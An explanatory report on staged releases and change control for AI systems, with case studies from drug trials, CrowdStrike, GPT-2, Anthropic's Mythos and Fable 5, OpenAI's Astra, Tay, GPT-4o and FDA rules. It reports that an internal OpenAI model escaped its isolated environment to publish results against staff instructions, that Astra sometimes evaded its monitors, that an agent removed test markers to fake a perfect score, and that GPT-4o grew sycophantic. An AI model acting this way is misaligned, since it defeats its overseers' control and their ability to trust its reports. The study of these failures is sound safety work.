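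Tomek Korbak, OpenAI's former technical contact for outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI had recently dismissed him and two other safety researchers, so he is not a neutral witness. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a review is not independent if the company can approve the reviewers and choose which staff they meet. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support much of what both critics say.

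OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. It also has a legitimate reason for some of the limits. AI companies fear that evaluators could carry secrets to competitors, as The Straits Times reported, and a company can reasonably screen people for security risks and conflicts of interest. These concerns do not explain the narrow scope. As thezvi points out, none of the four assessors is assigned to check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

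Transluce negotiated some protection against these limits. It can take disputes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive its unredacted findings. It plans to publish what access it requested, what OpenAI declined and how each refusal affected its conclusions. The office agent's developer could let its reviewers publish the same information at almost no cost, so that customers could tell whether a test had found nothing or the developer had not allowed it.

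## Releasing in stages

Reviewers can test a safety case only against failures they think of. Others appear once customers use the product, and a staged release limits how many customers encounter them. Before each stage, the developer has to decide who gets the new version, what it may do, how long the stage lasts, what the team will watch, and which results mean continue, hold or withdraw. For the May version of the office agent, the plan might be:

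| Stage | Who gets the May version | What it may do | Length | Sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The developer's own staff | Send mail with the user's approval, but not delete files | 5 days | 10,000 |
| 2 | 1 per cent of customers | The same | 7 days | 70,000 |
| 3 | 10 per cent of customers | Delete files as well | 6 days | 600,000 |
| 4 | All customers | The same | Until the June version | About 1 million a day |

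The developer picks whole firms at random, because colleagues share files and the agent's memory carries over between sessions. The team watches for serious failures, such as a confidential file reaching a competitor, and plants faults to measure how many its monitors detect.

The release continues if a stage reaches its planned number of sessions without a serious failure and the monitors detect at least half the planted faults. After one serious failure, the team holds the release, adding no new customers until it has explained the failure. If the failure is bad enough, the team can instead withdraw the release, which returns everyone to the April version. After two serious failures, the team must withdraw it. The team also holds the release if a stage ends with too few sessions, because a week with little use is weak evidence.

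### How large a stage has to be

Suppose a serious failure occurs once in 100,000 sessions. The chance of at least one in n sessions is about

1 − e^(−n/100,000)

A stage of 30,000 sessions therefore has a 26 per cent chance of producing the failure, and a stage of 300,000 has a 95 per cent chance. If monitoring detects only half of these failures, a stage needs 600,000 sessions for a 95 per cent chance of catching one.

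At 1 per cent of the office agent's traffic, or 10,000 sessions a day, it takes 30 days to reach 300,000 sessions, by which time the June version is ready, and 60 days to reach 600,000. The third stage therefore uses 10 per cent of customers. A developer that wants to detect failures ten times rarer would need 6 million sessions, which would take 60 days even at 10 per cent, so it would have to update less often or accept that full release is part of the test.

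Customers suffer about six failures during 600,000 sessions, however the developer spreads out the sessions. But the size of the stage affects how many more failures occur after the first warning. If the team takes a day to confirm a failure and stop, a 10 per cent stage runs another 100,000 sessions and produces about one more failure. A 1 per cent stage runs another 10,000, with a one in ten chance of another failure. The small second stage is meant to catch frequent failures before the larger stage produces many more of them.

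The two-failure rule avoids withdrawing too many good versions. Suppose the developer would accept one serious failure in a million sessions. A version that fails at that rate has a 26 per cent chance of a noticed failure in the third stage, but only a 4 per cent chance of two. A version that fails once in 100,000 sessions has an 80 per cent chance of two noticed failures, about a 15 per cent chance of one, which leads to a hold, and about a 5 per cent chance of passing with none.

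### What a stage misses

Some harms take longer to appear than any stage lasts. If the agent shortens Anna's permission in May and sends her the wrong prices in September, an 18-day release would end too early to catch the error. The developer could keep a few volunteers on the May version for six months, but it would release five more updates before it had their results. It could also give some testers memories that are already months old, which is quicker, but the developer would have to guess what old memories look like.

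A limited release can also miss rare users. Suppose 20 of the agent's 20,000 customers write contracts in Arabic and English side by side. A release to a random 1 per cent of customers has an 82 per cent chance of including none of them. The developer can add such customers deliberately, but only if it already knows they are unusual.

Other effects appear only at scale. When 1 per cent of customers have the new version, only one in 10,000 exchanges between two customers' agents has it at both ends. If agents running the May version keep thanking each other for hours, the problem could go unnoticed until everyone has that version.

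### TGN1412 and CrowdStrike

On 13 March 2006, eight healthy men took part in the first human trial of TGN1412, an antibody made by TeGenero, at a research unit in Northwick Park Hospital in London. The men received their doses about ten minutes apart, six of them the drug and two a placebo. All six men given the drug had a severe immune reaction within 90 minutes of infusion, then became critically ill with organ failure. They all survived, but one lost parts of his fingers and toes. Suntharalingam and colleagues, who treated the men, described the case in the New England Journal of Medicine that year.

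The men received their doses ten minutes apart, so the eighth man's turn came 70 minutes after the first's. The reactions took about an hour to begin, so nearly everyone had received his dose before anyone fell ill. Waiting two hours after dosing the first man would probably have spared the other five who fell ill.

The dose was one five-hundredth of what monkeys had tolerated. Eastwood and colleagues (2010) later traced the difference to the drug's target, which certain immune cells carry in humans but not in those monkeys. Testing more monkeys would not have revealed the danger, so the trial's safety depended on how the doctors spaced the doses.

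A British expert group under the immunologist Gordon Duff recommended in December 2006 that researchers give such drugs to one person at a time and observe each before treating the next. It also recommended basing the first dose on the smallest amount likely to have any effect in people, as well as on the doses animals survive. European regulators added both ideas to their guidance in 2007. Neither idea settled what to do if a volunteer fell ill partway through a trial. In Rennes in January 2016, staff testing another drug, BIA 10-2474, gave five volunteers a further dose the morning after a sixth was hospitalised. The sixth volunteer died, and four of the other five developed neurological symptoms. The revised European guidance of 2017 put more weight on rules for stopping.

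CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, was not released in stages. The company released new versions of its main security program in stages, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. But it sent small files describing new kinds of attack to everyone at once. The file sent on 19 July called for 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20, so it tried to read memory it should not have, and Windows crashed. Earlier tests had never used the twenty-first input.

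CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. That protected computers that had not yet received it, but many that had received it crashed each time they started and could not download the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand. If the company had first sent the file to only 1 per cent of the computers that crashed, and had taken the same 78 minutes to react, about 85,000 would have crashed.

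In its root cause analysis that August, CrowdStrike announced that these files would go out to successive groups, with checks between them, and that customers could decide when to receive them. It had not staged them before because a delay leaves customers open to the newest attacks. But even a short first stage is enough to catch a fault that crashes computers within seconds. The doctors in London used stages, but spaced them too closely to catch a reaction that took an hour. CrowdStrike also had stages, but they did not apply to the kind of change that failed. A new standing instruction or monitor for the office agent can do as much damage as a new model, so these changes need to be released in stages too.

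### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI tried a different kind of staging in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text. The company worried that people would use it for spam and disinformation, so it released the weights in four sizes, starting with the smallest. The version with 124 million parameters (individual weights) came out in February, followed by 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. Anyone could download each version, so the stages limited the model's ability rather than the number of users.

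OpenAI used the months between stages to gather evidence. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text on a ten-point scale. The second size scored 6.07, the third 6.72 and the largest 6.91. OpenAI cited the small final increase as a reason to release the largest. It also reported seeing "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

Critics thought the company was too cautious. Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning researcher, accused it of spreading fear and making its work impossible to reproduce. In August 2019 two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own model, which was the same size as the company's largest and took about $50,000 of computing to train. Withholding a model gives little protection once outsiders can rebuild it that cheaply.

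In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI described its approach to GPT-2 as outsized caution relative to the model's apparent power. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and later left the company, objected that this rewrote history. He argued that OpenAI released GPT-2 in steps and shared lessons at each one, which is how the company now says it prefers to work. The lack of misuse is consistent with both a harmless model and a release slow enough for people to prepare, so it does not settle the argument. The downside of the delay is clearer, since researchers waited nine months for a model that others had largely reproduced in six.

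### A long-running model inside OpenAI

Staff are the first users of most models. In July 2026, OpenAI described what it had learned from the restricted internal release of a model built to work alone for long periods. During one evaluation, staff asked the model to improve the training of a small language model and post the results only to the company's internal chat. The benchmark's instructions asked for a public submission, and the model followed those instead. Where earlier models had given up, it spent an hour finding a weakness in its isolated environment and then published the results.

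OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other participants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cited it. An internal stage can therefore have irreversible effects, even when the developer stops the model within hours. This leak was harmless, but a leaked password or customer list would have spread the same way.

Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. In one of the missed cases, the model tried without good reason to get into other employees' computing environments. The attempt failed, but a customer might not consider it minor. OpenAI reported no serious breach in the several weeks after access resumed, but it did not say how many sessions ran in that time, which makes the result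 hard to interpret.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic stopped the release of one model, Claude Mythos Preview, at the next stage, a group of chosen partners. According to its *System Card* (2026), the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without help. For the first time, Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review before allowing widespread internal use, mainly to make sure that the model would not damage internal systems. Staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026. Six weeks later, Anthropic announced that it would give the model only to organisations that maintain important software, for defensive work under Project Glasswing.

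Anthropic's written policy did not require this. The company judged that catastrophic risks remained low and said the decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The decision reflects well on its judgement in this case, but customers and competitors could not have predicted it from the policy.

Outsiders disagreed about whether the restriction was sincere. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*, noted that the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. InfoQ (2026) described a Reddit discussion in which commenters wondered whether the restriction was marketing and brought up GPT-2. The comparison is weak in one respect, because the worry about GPT-2 was mostly a forecast of what people might do with it, whereas software makers can check a reported vulnerability.

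### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to Glasswing partners, and Fable 5, with much stronger ones, went to the public. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company had earlier made wider access conditional on building sufficient safeguards. Goldman's *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic had secretly restricted the model's usefulness for AI research and dropped the policy a day later, after researchers complained of sabotage. Hidden limits make a release stage less reliable as a test, because users who get a poor answer cannot tell a fault from a restriction.

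At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US government ordering it to block all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no specific reason, and that the company believed the government had learned of a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards.

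The order was a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce. Bloomberg, which saw a copy, reported that he threatened criminal and civil penalties (reprinted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the order. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when an export might end up with military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia.

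Mayer Brown considers both uses new. The department had said in published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export, and it had never used the second rule to require a licence for every foreigner worldwide. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked what standard the department had applied, whether other models had the same abilities, and whether the department had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first.

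The two sides' accounts of what led to the order overlap only partly. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). He acknowledged that other departments had not reviewed it and said that the law did not require them to.

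Kessler attributed the assessment to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic reports that researchers at the same centre tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. Both statements can be true if the centre thought that even strong safeguards left too much risk, but nobody has published an evaluation showing this. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* cites anonymous sources for a possible fear that a group linked to China would gain access. The Amazon report is therefore the best-supported trigger, but the government's reason for treating it as an emergency remains unproven.

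On 26 June Lutnick let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic also agreed to give the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards.

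Two gaps in the staging made the suspension worse. Anthropic could not withdraw the model from one group of users without withdrawing it from all of them, although it could keep its older models running. It had also predicted at launch that people would get past some of the safeguards, but neither it nor the government had settled how serious a case would justify withdrawal. Anthropic has since proposed four ways to measure how serious a technique is: how much it adds to existing tools, how many harmful tasks it works for, how little effort an attack takes with it, and how easily others can find it. On Anthropic's own evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first. These measures are most useful if the people who can stop a release accept them before the next case.

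### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI staged Astra's release partly by function. After judging that the model might reach its Critical level of cyber capability, the company began with restricted internal use. On 1 September 2026 it announced that Astra met that level, and two days later it released a general version. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that this version reviews and patches code but refuses requests such as those to show how to exploit a flaw. A small group of testers received the more advanced cyber functions, and OpenAI planned to widen access through Daybreak, its programme for defenders.

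The figures below compare Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The first two rows come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and the others from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused cyber requests designed to get past its training | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tried to attack planted targets outside a very hard hacking task | 56% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
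| Unintended outcomes in simulated office work | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Obeyed malicious instructions hidden in content, within 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |

These are large improvements, but none of the figures is a failure rate in ordinary use, because OpenAI deliberately chose difficult cases. The first figure also understates how often a persistent attacker could succeed. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once 59 per cent of the time. Real attempts are not independent, though, and OpenAI uses classifiers and account monitoring in addition to the model's own refusals. OpenAI warns that the test behind the zero in the second row covered two planted services and gives limited evidence about other tasks.

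In the office results, unauthorised transactions fell from 6.8 to 4.3 per cent when OpenAI gave Astra rules about asking for the user's confirmation. The rate of data leaks did not fall; it was 4.3 per cent without the rules and 4.5 per cent with them. A model asks for confirmation only when it identifies an action as risky, and it may not identify a file as confidential.

OpenAI also monitors every external session in which Astra uses tools. If the monitor suspects an unauthorised action in ChatGPT or in Codex, its coding product, it can pause the task for the user to review. For customers who connect their own programs, the task stops. But Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol did, and when testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Because monitors can miss failures this way, a stage can establish less. In the office agent's plan, if monitors noticed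 one serious failure in ten instead of one in two, the third stage would need 3 million sessions instead of 600,000.

Withholding functions protects the public from a danger OpenAI had already identified, but unlike limiting the number of users, it does little to reveal unexpected faults in the functions that everyone receives. To find those faults, a developer still needs to release the system to small groups, with time between releases.

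### Why released weights cannot come back

Anthropic switched off Fable 5 within hours, but no developer can switch off a model whose weights people have downloaded. The developer can take down its own copy and change the licence, but it cannot delete other copies or make their owners install a correction. Anyone who holds the weights can also weaken the model's safeguards. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that a small amount of further training can remove much of a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests.

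Giving weights to a small group first offers limited protection. In February 2023 Meta gave researchers who applied the weights of its model LLaMA, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly. If 1,000 people each have a one in 1,000 chance of leaking a file, the chance of at least one leak is 63 per cent.

A developer that intends to publish a model's weights can first run the model as a hosted service. It can also test how dangerous others could make the model. Before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and judged that the copy stayed below the company's High threshold. This is the right kind of test for an irreversible step, but the result holds only until someone finds a better training method.

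An irreversible release also has an advantage. Fable 5's customers lost access to it overnight because of a dispute they had no part in. Nobody could have taken a downloaded model away from them, and some firms will reasonably accept a weaker model in exchange for that security.

### Who waits while others have access

Restricted access favours organisations that are already powerful. Anthropic chose partners that maintain important software, which are often large companies, and the first permission it received to restore Mythos 5 covered only American organisations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes allies whose cyber capabilities suffered when the controls cut off their access. OpenAI accepts that Astra's limits will block some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber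 tools*.

The best reply is that people who could never have joined the programme still benefit from it. If a browser maker uses Mythos to find and repair a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer. Opening the model to everyone on the first day would have let attackers find the same flaws before anyone had repaired them.

This works less well for a hospital that takes weeks to install updates. A published patch helps attackers see what was wrong, and in Anthropic's tests Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a known Windows flaw. Once attackers have a similar model, users who update slowly are in more danger after a patch is released than before. The makers of small programs that no partner examines also gain nothing until they get access. A short head start for the maintainers of widely used software is therefore easy to defend, but the case for it weakens with each month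 that other defenders have to wait.

Developers can loosen restrictions in steps. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic rewrote the rules for the model's biology classifier after launch to allow more harmless work while still blocking dangerous requests. Anthropic has been slower to widen access to the Mythos models. In June a company representative could give no clear timeline for a broader programme, and in September Mythos 5.1 was still limited to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). A developer could publish the conditions for joining at the start, reserve places for small organisations and foreign defenders, and set a date by which it must either widen access or explain why not.

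## Controlling updates and learning after release

The June version of the office agent is nearly ready by the time every customer has the May version. Some customers also want the agent to pay invoices or remember a full year of work. The developer cannot fully review every change, so it needs a way to decide which changes the May approval already covers.

### Which changes need a fresh approval

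An approval depends on evidence, so a change needs a new approval if it takes the system outside the conditions in which the team gathered that evidence. The amount of work a change takes is a poor guide to whether it needs a new approval. For example, Boeing's engineers only had to raise a limit to let the MCAS flight-control software move the 737 MAX's stabiliser four times as far.

When a model's weights change, every earlier test result that depends on the model is out of date. For updates that train the same base model in the same way on another month's data, the developer can decide in advance which tests to repeat and what scores to require. If an update uses a different base model or changes what training rewards, the old tests may no longer cover the right faults, so the update needs a full review.

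A new tool or permission needs a new approval even if the weights haven't changed, because it creates hazards that nobody has analysed. For example, an agent that can pay invoices can lose a customer's money in ways that an agent that only reads them cannot. Better tools can also make a model more capable than its tests suggested. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, treats a one-time test of a model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model may do in real use. The company also records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk may no longer hold.

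If the developer extends an agent's memory limit from six months to twelve, the agent will act on older memories than any test included. New users can also take the agent outside the tested conditions, because a firm with 5,000 staff shares files differently from one with 50. The developer's evidence may stop applying even when the developer has changed nothing, for example if a customer connects the agent to its payroll or a mail provider changes how it labels outside addresses.

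### Freezing, planning ahead or reassessing

The strictest policy is to end a system's learning before release, so that the system in service is the one the regulator examined. Aviation regulators have preferred this so far. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers models that finish learning before approval and stay frozen afterwards. The FAA's 2024 roadmap distinguishes "learned" from "learning" AI and proposes to deal with learned AI first.

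A frozen model still needs monitoring after release. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, a paper on European rules, points out that a static model loses accuracy as patients, clinical practice and measuring conditions change. Accident reports may not reveal this loss. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026), a paper on monitoring medical AI, notes that the American database of adverse events cannot record a gradual decline, because a decline is not a reportable event.

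At the other extreme, reviewers can reassess the system after every change. This gives the best evidence about each version if the reviewers have time to assess it properly. Cursor, which can ship a new version of its coding model every five hours, would need up to 144 reviews a month. Frequent reassessment can also discourage repairs. Under current European rules, an update to a medical device may require a new assessment, and the cost often leads manufacturers to sell devices whose models never change.

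A third policy is to approve a limited set of changes in advance, along with the tests each must pass. The developer can then reuse a procedure that reviewers have examined once. This works only for changes that people can foresee and know how to test. Developers can also combine the policies. *Cardiovascular Sciences Research Consortium Think Tank*, a report on heart monitoring in clinical trials, suggests letting a device learn in settings where mistakes matter less, then freezing its model until the next planned version. The office agent's developer could freeze the weights between releases, approve a procedure for monthly retraining, and fully review any new permission.

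### Change control plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed form of advance approval. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the agency normally evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. The agency proposed the predetermined change control plan in 2019, and Congress gave it a legal basis in 2022. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), is not binding but describes what the agency expects of manufacturers.

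A manufacturer submits the plan with its application to sell the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without another application. The plan has three parts:

- The **description of modifications** lists the specific changes. For software that examines photographs of skin, one might be retraining on pictures from a new model of phone.
- The **modification protocol** sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and deliver the update. It includes the scores a new version must reach.
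- The **impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and considers how the changes affect one another and what they do together.

Some changes still need a new application. For example, the FDA authorised the skin software for doctors, so selling it directly to patients would need one. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that a plan is not "blanket permission for autonomous learning".

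Few manufacturers have such a plan. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues at Washington University found plans for only 43 (5.4 per cent) of 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 72 per cent of these plans reported a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users. Dabek and colleagues call the low number a possible missed opportunity and say that the barriers remain unidentified. One likely barrier is that manufacturers have to predict their changes when they apply, which is difficult for a new kind of product.

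Fibresolve, made by the American company IMVARIA, is one of the few devices with a plan and a published update. It analyses chest scans to help doctors recognise idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. The second version adds a neural network that also considers the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If those details are missing, the software uses the first version.

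Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, compared the two versions on the same 300 patients, of whom 83 had the disease. IMVARIA took part in the study. The protocol required statistical evidence that the new version was less than 10 percentage points worse, both at detecting the disease and at ruling it out. The first version detected the disease in 34 of the 83 patients and the second in 37, while false alarms among the other 217 fell from 29 to 26. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the change in detection ran from 1.2 points worse to 9.1 points better, so the update passed. This is good evidence that the second version is not much worse than the first, though only weak evidence that it is better.

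Two features of the test would matter more for later updates. A ten-point margin is wide for software that finds only 41 per cent of cases, since a version that found 33 per cent could in principle pass a large enough study. The test also used the same patients as the test of the first version. If IMVARIA keeps using them, it may gradually select changes that suit those 300 people in particular, so a third version should be tested on new patients.

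### The European rules on systems that learn

Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, before it goes on the market. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. For systems that keep learning, Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment.

This resembles the American plan but has much less detail. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how precisely providers must describe changes. A provider that writes "monthly retraining to improve accuracy" cannot be sure that this is enough. Medical devices also come under a separate regulation with its own concept of a significant change. A proposed reform would add change control plans to that regulation.

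Article 15(4) requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs distort the data it later learns from. Suppose a firm uses the office agent to sort job applications, and the agent favours graduates of one university. Managers interview and hire more of them, and the next month's training data seem to confirm the preference. Retraining on those data might be a change the provider described in advance, so a system can satisfy Article 43(4) and still break Article 15(4).

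Neither rule applies to high-risk systems yet. The duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act, which include recruitment, and a year later for AI in regulated products. Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The office agent would not usually count as high-risk, but it could if the developer sold it to sort job applications.

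### Microsoft's Tay

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot that imitated a 19-year-old American woman and learned from its conversations on Twitter. The company had good reason to be confident, because its similar Chinese chatbot, Xiaoice, had reportedly held more than 40 million conversations without a major incident. By the rule of three, the rate of such incidents would be below about 1 in 13 million conversations, but only for the people who used Xiaoice.

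Twitter users soon began feeding Tay racist and sexist messages, and within hours it was posting similar ones to others, including Holocaust denial. Microsoft deleted some of the posts, then took Tay offline about 16 hours after launch, by which time it had tweeted more than 96,000 times. *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) reported that Peter Lee, the company's head of research, had apologized. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack that had exploited a vulnerability.

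The evidence only partly supports the common account that Tay was corrupted by what it learned. Tay made many of its worst posts because users told it to repeat their words. Microsoft never made clear whether it had built in that function or Tay had learned it. Other offensive posts were not repetitions, so the function does not explain them.

Microsoft had foreseen some of the danger and given Tay safe, prepared answers about a few subjects, such as the killing of Eric Garner by New York police. Harvard's *TayTweets with Trolls*, a student's analysis written a year later, suggests that staff could have chosen which conversations Tay learned from, or limited its learning to private messages, where troublemakers would have had no audience. The company could also have let a copy of Tay learn from the day's conversations and tested it before putting it online. Tay would then have learned nothing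 new on its first day, although users could still have made it repeat their words.

A week later, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back on Twitter during a test. It posted about drugs, then repeated "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second, and these messages appeared in the feeds of more than 200,000 followers. This could happen because Microsoft had kept the bot's public account accessible from its test system.

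### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Tay changed in public without anyone approving each change, but the GPT-4o update failed even after a full approval process. OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each one, staff tested many small adjustments separately, then combined them in one model and tested that. The April update combined changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data.

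OpenAI's first explanation, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. In its longer account of 2 May, OpenAI also explained how the review missed the problem. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, while tests for problems such as deception served mainly to track progress.

Staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the hands-on testing did not specifically check for it. Some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Managers set their doubts aside because the small group of users who had tried the model liked it. OpenAI now calls that decision "the wrong call".

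The user trial was a poor check on this change. Part of the new training signal came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the trial used the same kind of ratings, along with people's preferences and usage. Flattery can raise all of these, so the trial could miss flattery that the training had encouraged. The testers' unease was the only evidence that did not depend on whether users were pleased.

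OpenAI announced several changes to its process:

- Problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality can now block a release, even if the evidence is a tester's judgement and the user trial looks good.
- Tests for sycophancy become part of the deployment process.
- Some updates may go first to volunteers who want to give direct feedback.
- The company will announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

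The new sycophancy tests should catch the same fault if it returns. Letting testers' doubts block a release is more valuable, because it could also catch faults that have no test yet. But OpenAI did not specify how many testers have to object, or who decides whether their doubts are serious. Without such a rule, managers could again have to weigh testers' doubts against good numbers.

### Agents that rewrite themselves

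OpenAI's staff knew when they were changing GPT-4o, but an agent that updates its own memory, tools or weights can change many times a day without anyone deciding that it should. Shao and colleagues found that their coding agent refused far fewer harmful requests after it had stored strategies from its own work. They also studied agents that changed in other ways.

To test how changes in weights affect safety, the researchers examined models that had trained themselves with Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model invents programming tasks and learns by solving them. Every model was less safe afterwards. In another experiment, they measured safety every ten steps over 200 steps of training and found that it declined gradually, although the invented tasks contained nothing explicitly harmful. Another agent, trained to operate a computer by practising the tasks it had failed, lost its ability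 to refuse harmful instructions and no longer avoided fraudulent websites.

Changes in memory could have a much more sudden effect. The researchers simulated 100 rounds of customer service and gave the agent ten test requests after every ten rounds. Its safety stayed about the same until round 60, when it collapsed. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and then treated refunds as a way to please customers. Ten requests is a small test, but the result suggests that a monthly check is not enough for an agent with a memory. The office agent's developer would also need to watch for sudden changes in the agent's behavior, such as a jump in the number of files it shares.

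Tools caused a different problem. The researchers gave agents built on eight leading models 25 pairs of tasks. Each pair began with a harmless task that encouraged the agent to write a tool, followed by a similar task that involved a security risk. On average, the agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5 per cent of the time. In a separate example, an agent wrote a tool to remove names and phone numbers from customer records, then used it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postcodes that could identify patients. These results show that approving a tool for one task is weak evidence that it is safe for another. They do not show a decline in safety, because there was no comparison with agents that wrote no tools.

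An automated search spent 20 rounds looking for the agent workflow (the order in which an agent calls the model and combines the answers) that solved the most programming problems. The winning workflow produced three answers and chose one of them. With it, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 54.4 to 83.1 per cent. The selection step tended to pick the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request was often the most dangerous. A reviewer who read only the description of the workflow would probably have thought it harmless and approved it.

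The researchers tried simple remedies, mostly added instructions. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, raised its refusal rate from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent, far below the original 99.4. An instruction about safety in the workflow raised refusals from 5.6 to only 13.1 per cent. Further safety training raised the safe responses of one self-trained model from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent. None of these remedies restored the original level of safety, so it is better to keep a copy from before the change and go back to it.

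An agent that can edit its own code may also tamper with the tests meant to check it. In 2025, Jenny Zhang and colleagues built such an agent, the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose score on a set of software repairs rose from 20 to 50 per cent as it rewrote its own code. In a separate experiment, they rewarded it for no longer claiming to have used tools that it had not used. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers they used to detect the false claims. Tests, logs and approval rules therefore have to be kept where the agent cannot change them.

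### How small approved changes add up

People can approve every change to a system and still end up with one that nobody would have approved. This happens most easily when each version only has to be nearly as good as the one before. To prevent this, Afdideh and colleagues designed their system to compare every new version with the same fixed reference. They tested it on a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

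The first version detected 72.3 per cent of cases. The system rejects any version that detects fewer than 65 per cent, and sends a version to doctors for review if it is more than 1.5 percentage points below the first. If each version detected one point less than the last, the system would send the third to doctors for review. If it compared each version with the previous one instead, it would approve all of them until the ninth, which would fall below 65 per cent.

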